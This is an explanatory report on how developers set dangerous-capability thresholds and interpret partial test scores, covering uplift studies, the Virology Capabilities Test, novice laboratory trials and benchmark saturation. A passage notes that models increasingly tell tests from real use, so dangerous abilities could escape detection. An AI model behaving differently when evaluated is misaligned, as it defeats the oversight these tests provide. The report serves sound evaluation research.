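# Reporting and reading partial progress toward dangerous AI capability thresholds

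## What is a dangerous capability threshold, and how are models tested against it?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before release, and so do government institutes in Britain and the United States. Most of the tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. A developer usually sets a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of ability at which it says it must strengthen its safeguards or take other action. The tests exist largely to find out whether a new model has reached that threshold.

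Companies set out their thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary, though governments are beginning to regulate this area. OpenAI (2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the emerging requirements that its practices have to fit.

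Dangerous capability thresholds concern very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm from a convincing phishing email falls far short of that.

### From a threat model to a threshold

A threshold starts from a threat model, which describes who might do what harm, by what route, and what stops them now. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies in its guidance on cyber risk to write out each scenario in detail, including the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, their techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The analyst then looks for bottlenecks, which are stages where attackers now fail but an AI model could help them succeed.

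In biology, for example, suppose that written instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen are fairly easy to find, but the laboratory work stops most people with bad intentions because cultures die, steps go wrong, and nobody is there to explain why. The ability to watch for is then coaching a novice through that work. A model that can do this removes the obstacle, so its developer has to add another, such as filters that block the coaching. This reasoning depends on identifying the main obstacle correctly. If it is actually getting the starting material, a model that teaches laboratory technique very well changes less than its test scores suggest.

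Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each of its thresholds, called "critical capability levels", as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to lead to severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a biological threshold close to the example above. The threshold in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. Anthropic's safeguards for this threshold are classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), controls on which users may bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the defences, and tighter security.

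For cyberattacks, OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, with tools but without human intervention, it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was in August 2026 rewriting the framework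 that sets these thresholds. But it repeated the Critical conditions in September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), when it judged that one of its models had met them.

Several of these thresholds depend on how much a model adds beyond a baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help to would-be weapon makers with what the tools available in 2021 offered, and Google compares harm with a baseline without generative AI. A recipe that any search engine would have found in 2021 therefore doesn't count as added help.

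### The kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest tests. Developers commonly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that a malicious actor might want. OpenAI also has its own biological questions, written by domain experts, which cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. A question set runs quickly and gives a percentage of correct answers, which makes models easy to compare. But it only samples what a model knows, and a model may know how to rescue a failed culture without being able to guide a beginner through it. A low percentage can also mean that the model refused to answer, so OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse on safety grounds.

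Multi-step agent tasks come closer to testing what a model can do. The tester gives the model a computer and a goal and lets it work alone. In a capture-the-flag exercise, which is a standard form of hacking practice, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The result is the share of exercises it solves. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model attempts a whole attack on a simulated network. The tester can report a milestone score, which is the share of steps the model completes, or end-to-end success, which means the model completes the whole task without help. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes 22 before it gets stuck, its milestone score is 69% and its end-to-end success is zero.

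Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that called for better tests in early 2025, thought separate subtasks were useful mainly for telling weak models apart. It wanted a high score to require a model to identify the subtasks a job needs, work out how they relate, and chain them together, all without supervision, as an attacker has to.

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Suppose that 50 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure using the ordinary internet, and another 50 attempt it with the model as well. Ten succeed without the model and 20 succeed with it, so the uplift is a ratio of 2, or a gain of 20 percentage points. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would also be a ratio of 2, but a gain of only 0.1 percentage points. With groups of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.04 to 3.8, so the result is compatible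 with anything from almost no help to a nearly fourfold increase in the success rate.

The fourth kind of test is expert red-teaming, in which specialists spend days or weeks trying to get a model to help with dangerous work or do it, and then assess the results. They produce a judgment. For example, a virologist may conclude that the model's advice would save a trained person some time but leave an untrained person stuck. That conclusion is hard to express as a number, but it may bear on the threshold more directly than any percentage does.

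Developers tend to run the least demanding tests first. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, they usually start by comparing the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than a model already judged safe to release, testing can often stop there. Otherwise, the developer tests whether the model can remove a particular bottleneck in the threat scenario. If it seems able to, the developer may simulate a large part of the scenario, for instance by having novices attempt its core steps with and without the model. Red-teaming and uplift studies take more people and time, but developers can learn more from them about what would happen outside the test.

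### Expert baselines, and ruling danger in or out

A score of 60% on a test means little without knowing how others scored. An expert baseline provides that comparison by measuring how human specialists perform on the same questions or tasks. For GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI recruited people with doctorates, who averaged 69.7%. According to figures collected by Open Philanthropy, OpenAI's o3 model then scored 87.7%, while the best earlier model had scored 56%. o3 therefore outscored the experts on these questions, but the comparison doesn't cover the rest of their work. It also depends on which experts took the test, how long they had, what tools they could use and how hard they tried. Interpreting a statement such as "40% of expert performance" is a separate problem.

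The right comparison group also depends on the threat model. Anthropic's biological threshold is about people with basic training, so the useful comparison is between such people working with and without the model. For a threshold about attacks on well-defended networks, the comparison group should be professional attackers. Open Philanthropy wanted baselines from both professionals and novices in many cases.

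Tests also differ in what a result can establish. A rule-out result is a score that would show with high confidence that a capability is absent, and a rule-in result is one that would show that it is present. Few tests can produce both. For example, a model that fails a short quiz on basic laboratory technique after an honest effort almost certainly cannot coach a novice through making a weapon, because coaching requires everything in the quiz and much more. A pass proves little, since a good textbook also contains the answers. Other tests are better suited to ruling a capability in, such as one in which the model has to find and exploit unknown flaws in a fully updated, well-defended browser. Success is strong evidence that the capability is present, because the task is a large part of the threat itself. Failure is less informative, because the model may have had bad luck with that browser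 or too little time.

Invented figures make the asymmetry easier to see. Suppose that before any testing the chance that a model has the dangerous ability is 50%.

| Test | Share of capable models that pass | Share of other models that pass | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 99% | 60% | 2% | 62% |
| Hard attack task | 50% | 1% | 34% | 98% |

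A model that fails the quiz is almost certainly below the threshold, and one that succeeds at the attack task has almost certainly reached it. Passing the quiz or failing the attack task is only weak evidence either way.

For years, easy tests were enough to rule out danger, because models failed them. As models improved, more of them passed these tests, and harder tests were scarce. Open Philanthropy complained that Cybench, a respected set of capture-the-flag exercises, measured a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability but did not directly test whether models could discover the most valuable zero-days. When a model passes a test like this, danger can no longer be ruled out, but nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards for this reason, after tests "could not rule out" that the models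 would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. "Could not rule out" has since become a formal finding, which OpenAI made about hacking in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Using tests to rule out a dangerous ability has also become less reliable. It assumes that the model performed as well as it could, but Bengio and colleagues note that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that a dangerous ability could therefore go undetected.

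### From a score to a verdict

A capability threshold is defined in words, and a model either meets it or doesn't, but test results come in degrees. OpenAI's models went from 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The company was then measuring them against its High threshold, which concerns operations on reasonably well-defended targets. The wording of that threshold doesn't correspond to any score on the exercise.

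Someone has to judge whether a model's test scores mean it has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores at which a model may have reached the capability. The scores and any caveats go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The decision also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and the company's leadership can reject the committee's recommendation. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model early, so that it does not reach the critical level between full assessments. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

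A threshold written as a test score would be simpler, but tests can stop being informative. When OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on a benchmark of exploit development, OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data (contamination) and built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A threshold tied to the old benchmark would have needed rewriting. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument instead, and acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Where Anthropic does put a number into a threshold, the number describes events in the world. One of its tests for automated AI research is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, so that one year brings the progress that would otherwise have taken two.

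A partial score can be misread in two opposite ways. One is to conclude that the threshold is still far off, which delays safeguards. The score was 27% in August 2025 and nearly tripled in three months, and in February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. A model can also be dangerous before it scores 100%, because an attacker may need only a few of the skills on the test. OpenAI itself regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do when others use it.

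The other error is to read a partial score as meaning that a model is almost at the threshold. A model that solves 76% of a set of exercises may have solved only the easier ones, and the set may contain nothing as hard as breaking into a well-run corporate network. In biology, the gap between test scores and real-world ability can be wider, since a model can correctly answer 90% of questions about laboratory protocols while the novice it advises still can't keep cultures alive. Acting on this error also causes problems, because the safeguards that go with a threshold get in the way of ordinary users. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense.

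## What can "40% of expert performance" mean?

Suppose a developer gives its new model and 20 experts the same 100 laboratory biology tasks. The experts solve 50 on average, and the model solves 20. The developer divides 20 by 50 and announces that the model has reached 40% of expert performance. The arithmetic is correct, but the developer could have described the same results quite differently.

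### The same results in other words

The developer could have reported that the model solved 20% of the tasks, a figure that doesn't depend on which experts take the test. But on its own, this figure makes the model look weaker than it is, because many readers would assume that an expert scores close to 100%.

Another option is to compare the model with individual experts. Suppose two of the 20 experts solved fewer tasks than the model and the other 18 solved more. The model then did better than 10% of the experts. Some readers will find that more alarming than "40% of expert performance" because the model has already outscored two working professionals, while others will notice that 18 beat it.

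None of these figures shows which tasks the model solved. Suppose only five of the 100 tasks deal with the stage where people trying to make a weapon now get stuck, and the model failed all five. Another model that solved those five and 15 others would also be at 40% of the expert average. It might remove the main obstacle to an attack even though its headline score made the danger look distant.

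A developer can also get 40% by measuring something else, such as the share of steps completed (a milestone score). If each of 100 tasks has ten steps, a model that finishes 20 tasks and completes an average of two and a half steps on each of the other 80 has done 400 of the 1,000 steps, or 40%, but only 20% of the tasks. The value of the partly finished tasks depends on who picks them up, since an expert might complete them and a novice probably couldn't.

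The number may instead be a success rate on a single hard task, where the model matches the expert's result in 40% of its attempts. An attacker who can try five times then has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.6⁵), if the attempts are independent. This only helps attackers who can recognize a success and can keep trying after a failure. Someone the police catch after one failed attempt has only the 40% chance. Repeated attempts also matter in the original test. A model that solves 20% of 100 tasks may solve the same 20 every time, or it may solve each task in one attempt out of five. With ten attempts at every task, the first model still solves 20, while the second solves about 89.

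Finally, 40% may be the share of the gap between novices and experts that the model closes:

share of the gap closed = (novices with the model − novices alone) ÷ (experts − novices alone)

If experts average 50 tasks, and novices solve 10 alone and 26 with the model, the model closes 16 ÷ 40, or 40%, of the gap between novices and experts. The assisted novices also reach 52% of the expert average, so the developer could publish either number. Both measure what people achieve with the model, so they are more relevant to a threshold about untrained people than the model's own score is.

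### Who the experts were

The original 40% can change even if the model doesn't. If the experts had been first-year doctoral students, they might have averaged 35 tasks, and the model would be at 57% of expert performance. If they had been senior scientists answering questions only within their own specialties, they might have averaged 65, and the model would be at 31%.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes judging AI systems against people in general, using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education who work with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. Such adults might solve four of the 100 biology tasks, which would put the model at 500% of the human baseline. That baseline could be sensible for a study of general intelligence, but a score against it is little evidence of whether a model can replace a trained virologist.

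The precision of the 40% figure also depends on the number of experts. If the scores of the 20 experts have a standard deviation of 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average of such experts runs from about 41 to 59 tasks, which puts the model between 34% and 49% of expert performance. With five experts and the same spread, the range is 27% to 79%, so 40% is a very rough estimate.

The experts' working conditions also affect the result. An expert with 15 minutes and a search engine will solve fewer tasks than the same person with a full day, specialist software and colleagues to consult. An expert who earns a flat fee per question also has a reason to hurry. Such conditions lower the experts' average, which raises the model's percentage and makes the model look closer to expert ability than it would if the experts had worked as they normally do.

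Readers often cannot check any of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. A language model located the relevant passages, and one researcher checked every entry against the source. Only 49 of the benchmarks had a human baseline, and 47 of those had a numerical score. Just one report stated a time limit for the human test-takers. These are mostly ordinary benchmarks, so the audit doesn't show how well developers document their tests of dangerous capabilities. For chemical and biological tests, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to state the experts' fields and the resources those experts could use.

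### The Virology Capabilities Test

Models outscore experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a widely used test, but its expert baseline needs careful reading. Its questions describe an experiment, often with a photograph, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, a research organization that works on pandemic prevention, describes how it made the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The team recruited virologists who had at least one year of graduate research experience and nearly six on average. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, of which 221 contain an image.

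For the baseline, virologists answered only questions chosen to match the specialties they had declared. This should have helped them, but they averaged 22.1%.

The answer format explains some of this. The test-taker sees between 4 and 10 statements and has to identify all the correct ones, so one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. As a rough illustration, a virologist who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets all seven statements in a question right only 21% of the time. Someone with 93% accuracy on each statement gets all seven right 60% of the time. A modest advantage on single statements can therefore produce a score nearly three times as high.

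The experts also worked alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. But virologists normally solve such problems by asking colleagues, as SecureBio points out. SecureBio attributes the low average to the answer key, which records the consensus of a few virologists. Individual virologists were worse at identifying that consensus than the team had expected. Models train on the writings of the whole field, which may give them something like the combined advice of many specialists. The answer key may also contain errors, since the team found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with it. So the 22.1% is the average score of specialists working alone for at most half an hour per question, and a laboratory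 group with a day to spend would presumably do better.

Models passed this baseline early. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first to beat the median virologist. SecureBio gave these results for later models:

| Model | Score on the VCT | Share of experts it outscored | Score as a percentage of the expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% | 152% |
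| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | 170% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% | 198% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score was 152% of the expert average, although a quarter of the experts still did better. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outscored every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. Once a model outscores every expert, comparing it with individual experts can't show further improvement, but the ratio of its score to the expert average can keep rising.

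SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the most recent figure. OpenAI's model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline that SecureBio now puts at 21.6%, or roughly 280% of expert performance. It also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test with fewer shortcuts to the answer. The score excludes questions the model refused, and SecureBio tested a version without OpenAI's biological classifiers. The score therefore measures what the model knows, and an ordinary user with the safeguards on would get less help.

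### Why "200% of expert" doesn't settle the matter

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports results in this form. Justen ran 27 models ten times each on eight tests and found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only part of the VCT. This does not establish that o3 was twice as capable as a virologist or had long since passed any threshold for biological weapons, though a reader could easily conclude both.

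The thresholds are broader than the VCT. Anthropic's, for instance, extends to deploying a weapon. The VCT covers one part of that work, diagnosing and fixing problems in the laboratory. It doesn't test whether anyone can obtain the starting material, carry out the procedure by hand or release the result. Its makers also left out material they considered too hazardous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than "end-to-end biological misuse capability".

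The questions are also written in an expert's words. Somebody has already noticed that the experiment failed, picked out the relevant details and described them with the right vocabulary. A novice would have to do all of this to get equally good answers, and would then have to recognize the wrong ones. SecureBio replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where these questions arise, which is plausible but not something the VCT tests.

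Using the expert average as the threshold would also produce strange results. Gemini 1.5 Pro would have crossed it in early 2024. Code World Model, an open model built for programming, would roughly meet it too. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), its virology scores are about the same as the experts' but no better than those of other open models.

The high scores are still important evidence. They show that a model can give troubleshooting advice that normally takes years of training to give, on problems where virologists think people are most likely to fail without an experienced guide. If the lack of such a guide stops would-be attackers, much of that obstacle is gone. A developer can no longer argue that its model is safe because its advice is poor. It is still uncertain how much of the advice a novice can use.

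Zhang and colleagues tested this by having ten novices from non-science backgrounds take several biology tests on a computer, alternating between internet access alone and internet access plus models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On the VCT, the novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The novices' gain of 22.6 percentage points was 132% of the 17.1-point gap between novices without AI and experts. On a related test about dangerous human pathogens, the novices rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, again passing the experts, who scored 31.0%. On a test of general molecular biology, they scored 25.3% with AI, below the experts' 32.5%.

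The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could have. The study's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The result also includes 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds who did coding tasks. The study is strong evidence that AI helps beginners answer hard biology questions, but the virology scores come from only ten people, and the study did not test lab work.

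### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. They had to work out how to do five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals and equipment but no protocols, and assessed their samples without knowing who had used AI.

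The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. On the cell task alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also completed that task about six days sooner.

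The effect was much weaker than the screen-based results would suggest, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate hindrance to a gain large enough to worry a biosecurity official.

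The results for partial progress were more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. A report could truthfully state that AI users were more likely to complete nearly every step, or that they were no more likely to finish. The trial lasted eight weeks, and more time might have turned some of that progress into completed work.

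In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found a cause other than the lack of hands-on skill that many people had blamed for the result. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right fragments from a list, which is a computational problem that a good model should solve. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several fragments, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. Only 33 used the right fragments, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

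Those 12 successes are 16% of everyone in the AI group, 21% of the 56 whom the original analysis counted as correct, and 41% of the 29 whose plan could have worked. Only the 41% is evidence about hands-on skill, and it may overestimate the skill of novices in general, since people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Still, it suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants and handle badly written questions better.

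The cell-growing results also support this. Researchers had expected that task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The trial supports this claim for cell culture but much less for the full sequence, which about 94% of participants failed to complete. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for newer models, and Rodriguez and colleagues think a similar study with such models could find a larger effect.

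## Why are equal gains in score not equal steps toward a threshold?

Suppose a model scores 30% on a hacking test, its successor scores 50%, and the developer expects a model to cross the capability threshold at around 70%. The successor has covered half the distance to the threshold only if going from 50% to 70% is as big a step in capability as going from 30% to 50%, and the scores themselves are no evidence that it is.

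### Types of scale

An ordinal scale gives the order of things but not the size of the differences between them. If someone numbers three cups of water 1, 2 and 3 from coolest to warmest, the numbers are correct even if cups 1 and 2 are both lukewarm and cup 3 is boiling.

On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. In degrees Celsius, for example, water that goes from 10 to 20 warms by as much as water that goes from 80 to 90. But zero degrees Celsius is just the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Saying that one temperature is twice another requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the same water goes from 283 to 293, a rise of about 3.5%.

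"Halfway to the threshold" therefore requires at least an interval scale of ability. "40% of expert performance" requires a ratio scale if it refers to the experts' ability and not just their score.

Exam marks are harder to classify because they form a ratio scale as a count of correct answers (80 marks is twice 40) but are usually only ordinal as a measure of mathematical ability. On an exam with 80 marks for routine algebra and 20 for proofs, one student might go from 40 to 60 after a few weeks of drill, while another takes a year to go from 80 to 100 because she has to learn how to prove things. Both gained 20 marks, but hardly any teacher would say they made the same progress.

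### From the score to the danger

Judging danger from a score takes two inferences: one from the score to the skill the test measures, and one from that skill to the ability the threshold concerns. For example, an evaluator might use the share of capture-the-flag exercises a model solves to estimate its skill at such exercises, then use that estimate to judge how well it could break into a company's network, where nobody has planted a flaw for it to find. Each inference can produce the right ranking of models but badly wrong estimates of the gaps between them.

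For example, suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on the exercises. Their chances of breaking into a real network might be 1%, 2% and 30%, or they might be 20%, 28% and 30%. Both sets of chances rise with the scores, but in the first set only the third model poses much risk, while in the second the first model already poses most of the risk that the third does. Finding out which set is right takes evidence about real networks, because a longer or more precise test of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them.

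Sometimes a score measures an ability almost directly. For example, a password-cracking program that tries twice as many guesses per second is twice as fast at its job. Scores are much less direct measures of the abilities in capability thresholds, such as coaching a novice through laboratory work.

Even the ranking of models by score is only probably correct. If a developer trains a model heavily on one style of exercise, that model may outscore another that is better at real attacks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, acknowledges that this kind of optimization can lead it to overestimate some models' capabilities.

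### Floors, ceilings and saturation

A test is most informative about models whose ability is close to the difficulty of its questions. When the questions are far too hard, weak and middling models all score about zero, which is called a floor effect. A ceiling effect occurs when the questions are far too easy, so good and excellent models all score near 100%. A test is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them.

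On some tests, a model can score well above zero by guessing. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gets 25% on average, so a score of 40% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* appears to show a floor effect. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, found that leading models scored near zero on its hard hacking tasks until mid-2025 and then reached roughly 60% by late fall. Their scores on easy and medium tasks had been rising steadily for 18 months, so someone who followed only the hard tasks would have missed the earlier progress. Long chains of steps can also produce jumps like this, but a floor would hide earlier improvement even on tasks without them.

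A test designer can't avoid the problem just by choosing better questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that questions of similar difficulty measure finely over a narrow range of ability, while questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wide range but give noisy results because there are few at each level. More questions help in both cases, but they cost money, and good hacking tasks take a long time to write.

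A small gain in score can mean that a model barely improved, or that the test had little room left to show improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on short tasks in simulated network attacks, and from 51% to 52% on short tasks in evasion. The six-point gain is a poor measure of how much better Astra is at network attacks, because the score could not have risen any further. The evasion score had plenty of room to rise, so the one-point gain suggests that Astra is no better than Sol at those tasks. On long scenarios that require a whole attack, the rate rose from 27% to 59%.

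The highest achievable score on a test can also be well below 100%, because some questions are faulty or impossible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the example of ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test's creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch treats 65% as the maximum. OpenAI later reported 42.4% for Astra on an updated version. If the maximum is still about 65%, Astra solved roughly two thirds of what any model could have solved and had about 23 percentage points left to gain, rather than 58.

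Epoch also describes how saturation confused a public argument in spring 2026. People compared Anthropic's Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on tests where both scored close to the maximum, and some concluded that the two were about equally good at hacking. Newer, harder tests then showed a large gap in their ability to exploit flaws. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, so saturation was only part of the explanation.

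### OpenAI's old and new exploit tests

One of those newer tests, ExploitBench, was also saturated within a few months. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that each flaw has 16 markers of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses, and that a model earns full marks for a flaw if it reaches the last marker in any of five attempts. Sol scored 78.5%. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so a much stronger model could not have scored higher.

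Part of that score may also be memory. In one task Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw in front of it, recalled a different published flaw, and succeeded with that one. OpenAI's replacement test, mentioned earlier, uses only flaws disclosed after the period that Astra's training data covers. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* look very different from the old ones:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
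|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| New version, June–August 2026 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Astra's score is about 1.3 times Sol's on the old test and seven times Sol's on the new one. Neither ratio is a good measure of how much better Astra is. According to a footnote, Sol's 5.5% on the new test is an artifact of a 300-turn limit, and Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, which lowers the ratio to 3.4.

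Contamination is also unlikely to explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%. The old test gives credit for partial progress and counts the best of five attempts, while the new one measures how often the model gets as far as running its own code. (39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, so the figure presumably averages several attempts.) Some of the new flaws may not permit a full attack. Still, Astra is well ahead on both tests, and the new one leaves room for a better model to score higher.

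OpenAI has meanwhile retired its internal capture-the-flag exercises as saturated.

### The usual repair

Replacing saturated tests creates a new problem, because 39% on one test and 78% on another aren't comparable. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, addresses this by using the record of who answered what correctly to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Versions described in a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab can also account for guessing and for a question's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

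Epoch uses a similar method to combine many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope, α, is how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and it is shallow for a benchmark whose problems vary a lot in difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

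On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores σ(0), or 50%. A model one unit below the difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. The gain from 27% to 50% is therefore one unit of capability, and the gain from 50% to 88% is two. One more unit raises the score only from 88% to 95%.

Epoch's data show the same pattern on a set of problems modelled on an American high-school mathematics competition:

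| Models compared | Gain on the ECI | Score on the mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 7.8 points | 1% and 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 7.3 points | 16% and 66% |
| o4-mini and GPT-5, both at high effort | 6.1 points | 82% and 91% |

Gains of similar size on the index correspond to 6, 50 and 9 percentage points on the test. (The index partly depends on these same scores, so this illustrates the method but doesn't confirm it.)

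The zero and units of the ECI are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable. If Epoch had chosen 10 and 30, GPT-5 would have three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, but neither model would be any different, so the ECI is not a ratio scale. Epoch does regard it as linear, meaning that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150, which would make it an interval scale.

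### Where the units come from

But the equal units depend on assuming a logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves are possible, including lopsided ones that approach 0% and 100% at different speeds. Suppose four successive models score 27%, 50%, 88% and 99%. The table shows the size of each gain in capability under four assumptions, with the gain from 27% to 50% set to 1.

| Assumed curve | 27% to 50% | 50% to 88% | 88% to 99% |
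|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Logistic | 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Lopsided, reaches the top quickly: 1 − exp(−exp(x)) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Lopsided, reaches the top slowly: exp(−exp(−x)) | 1 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

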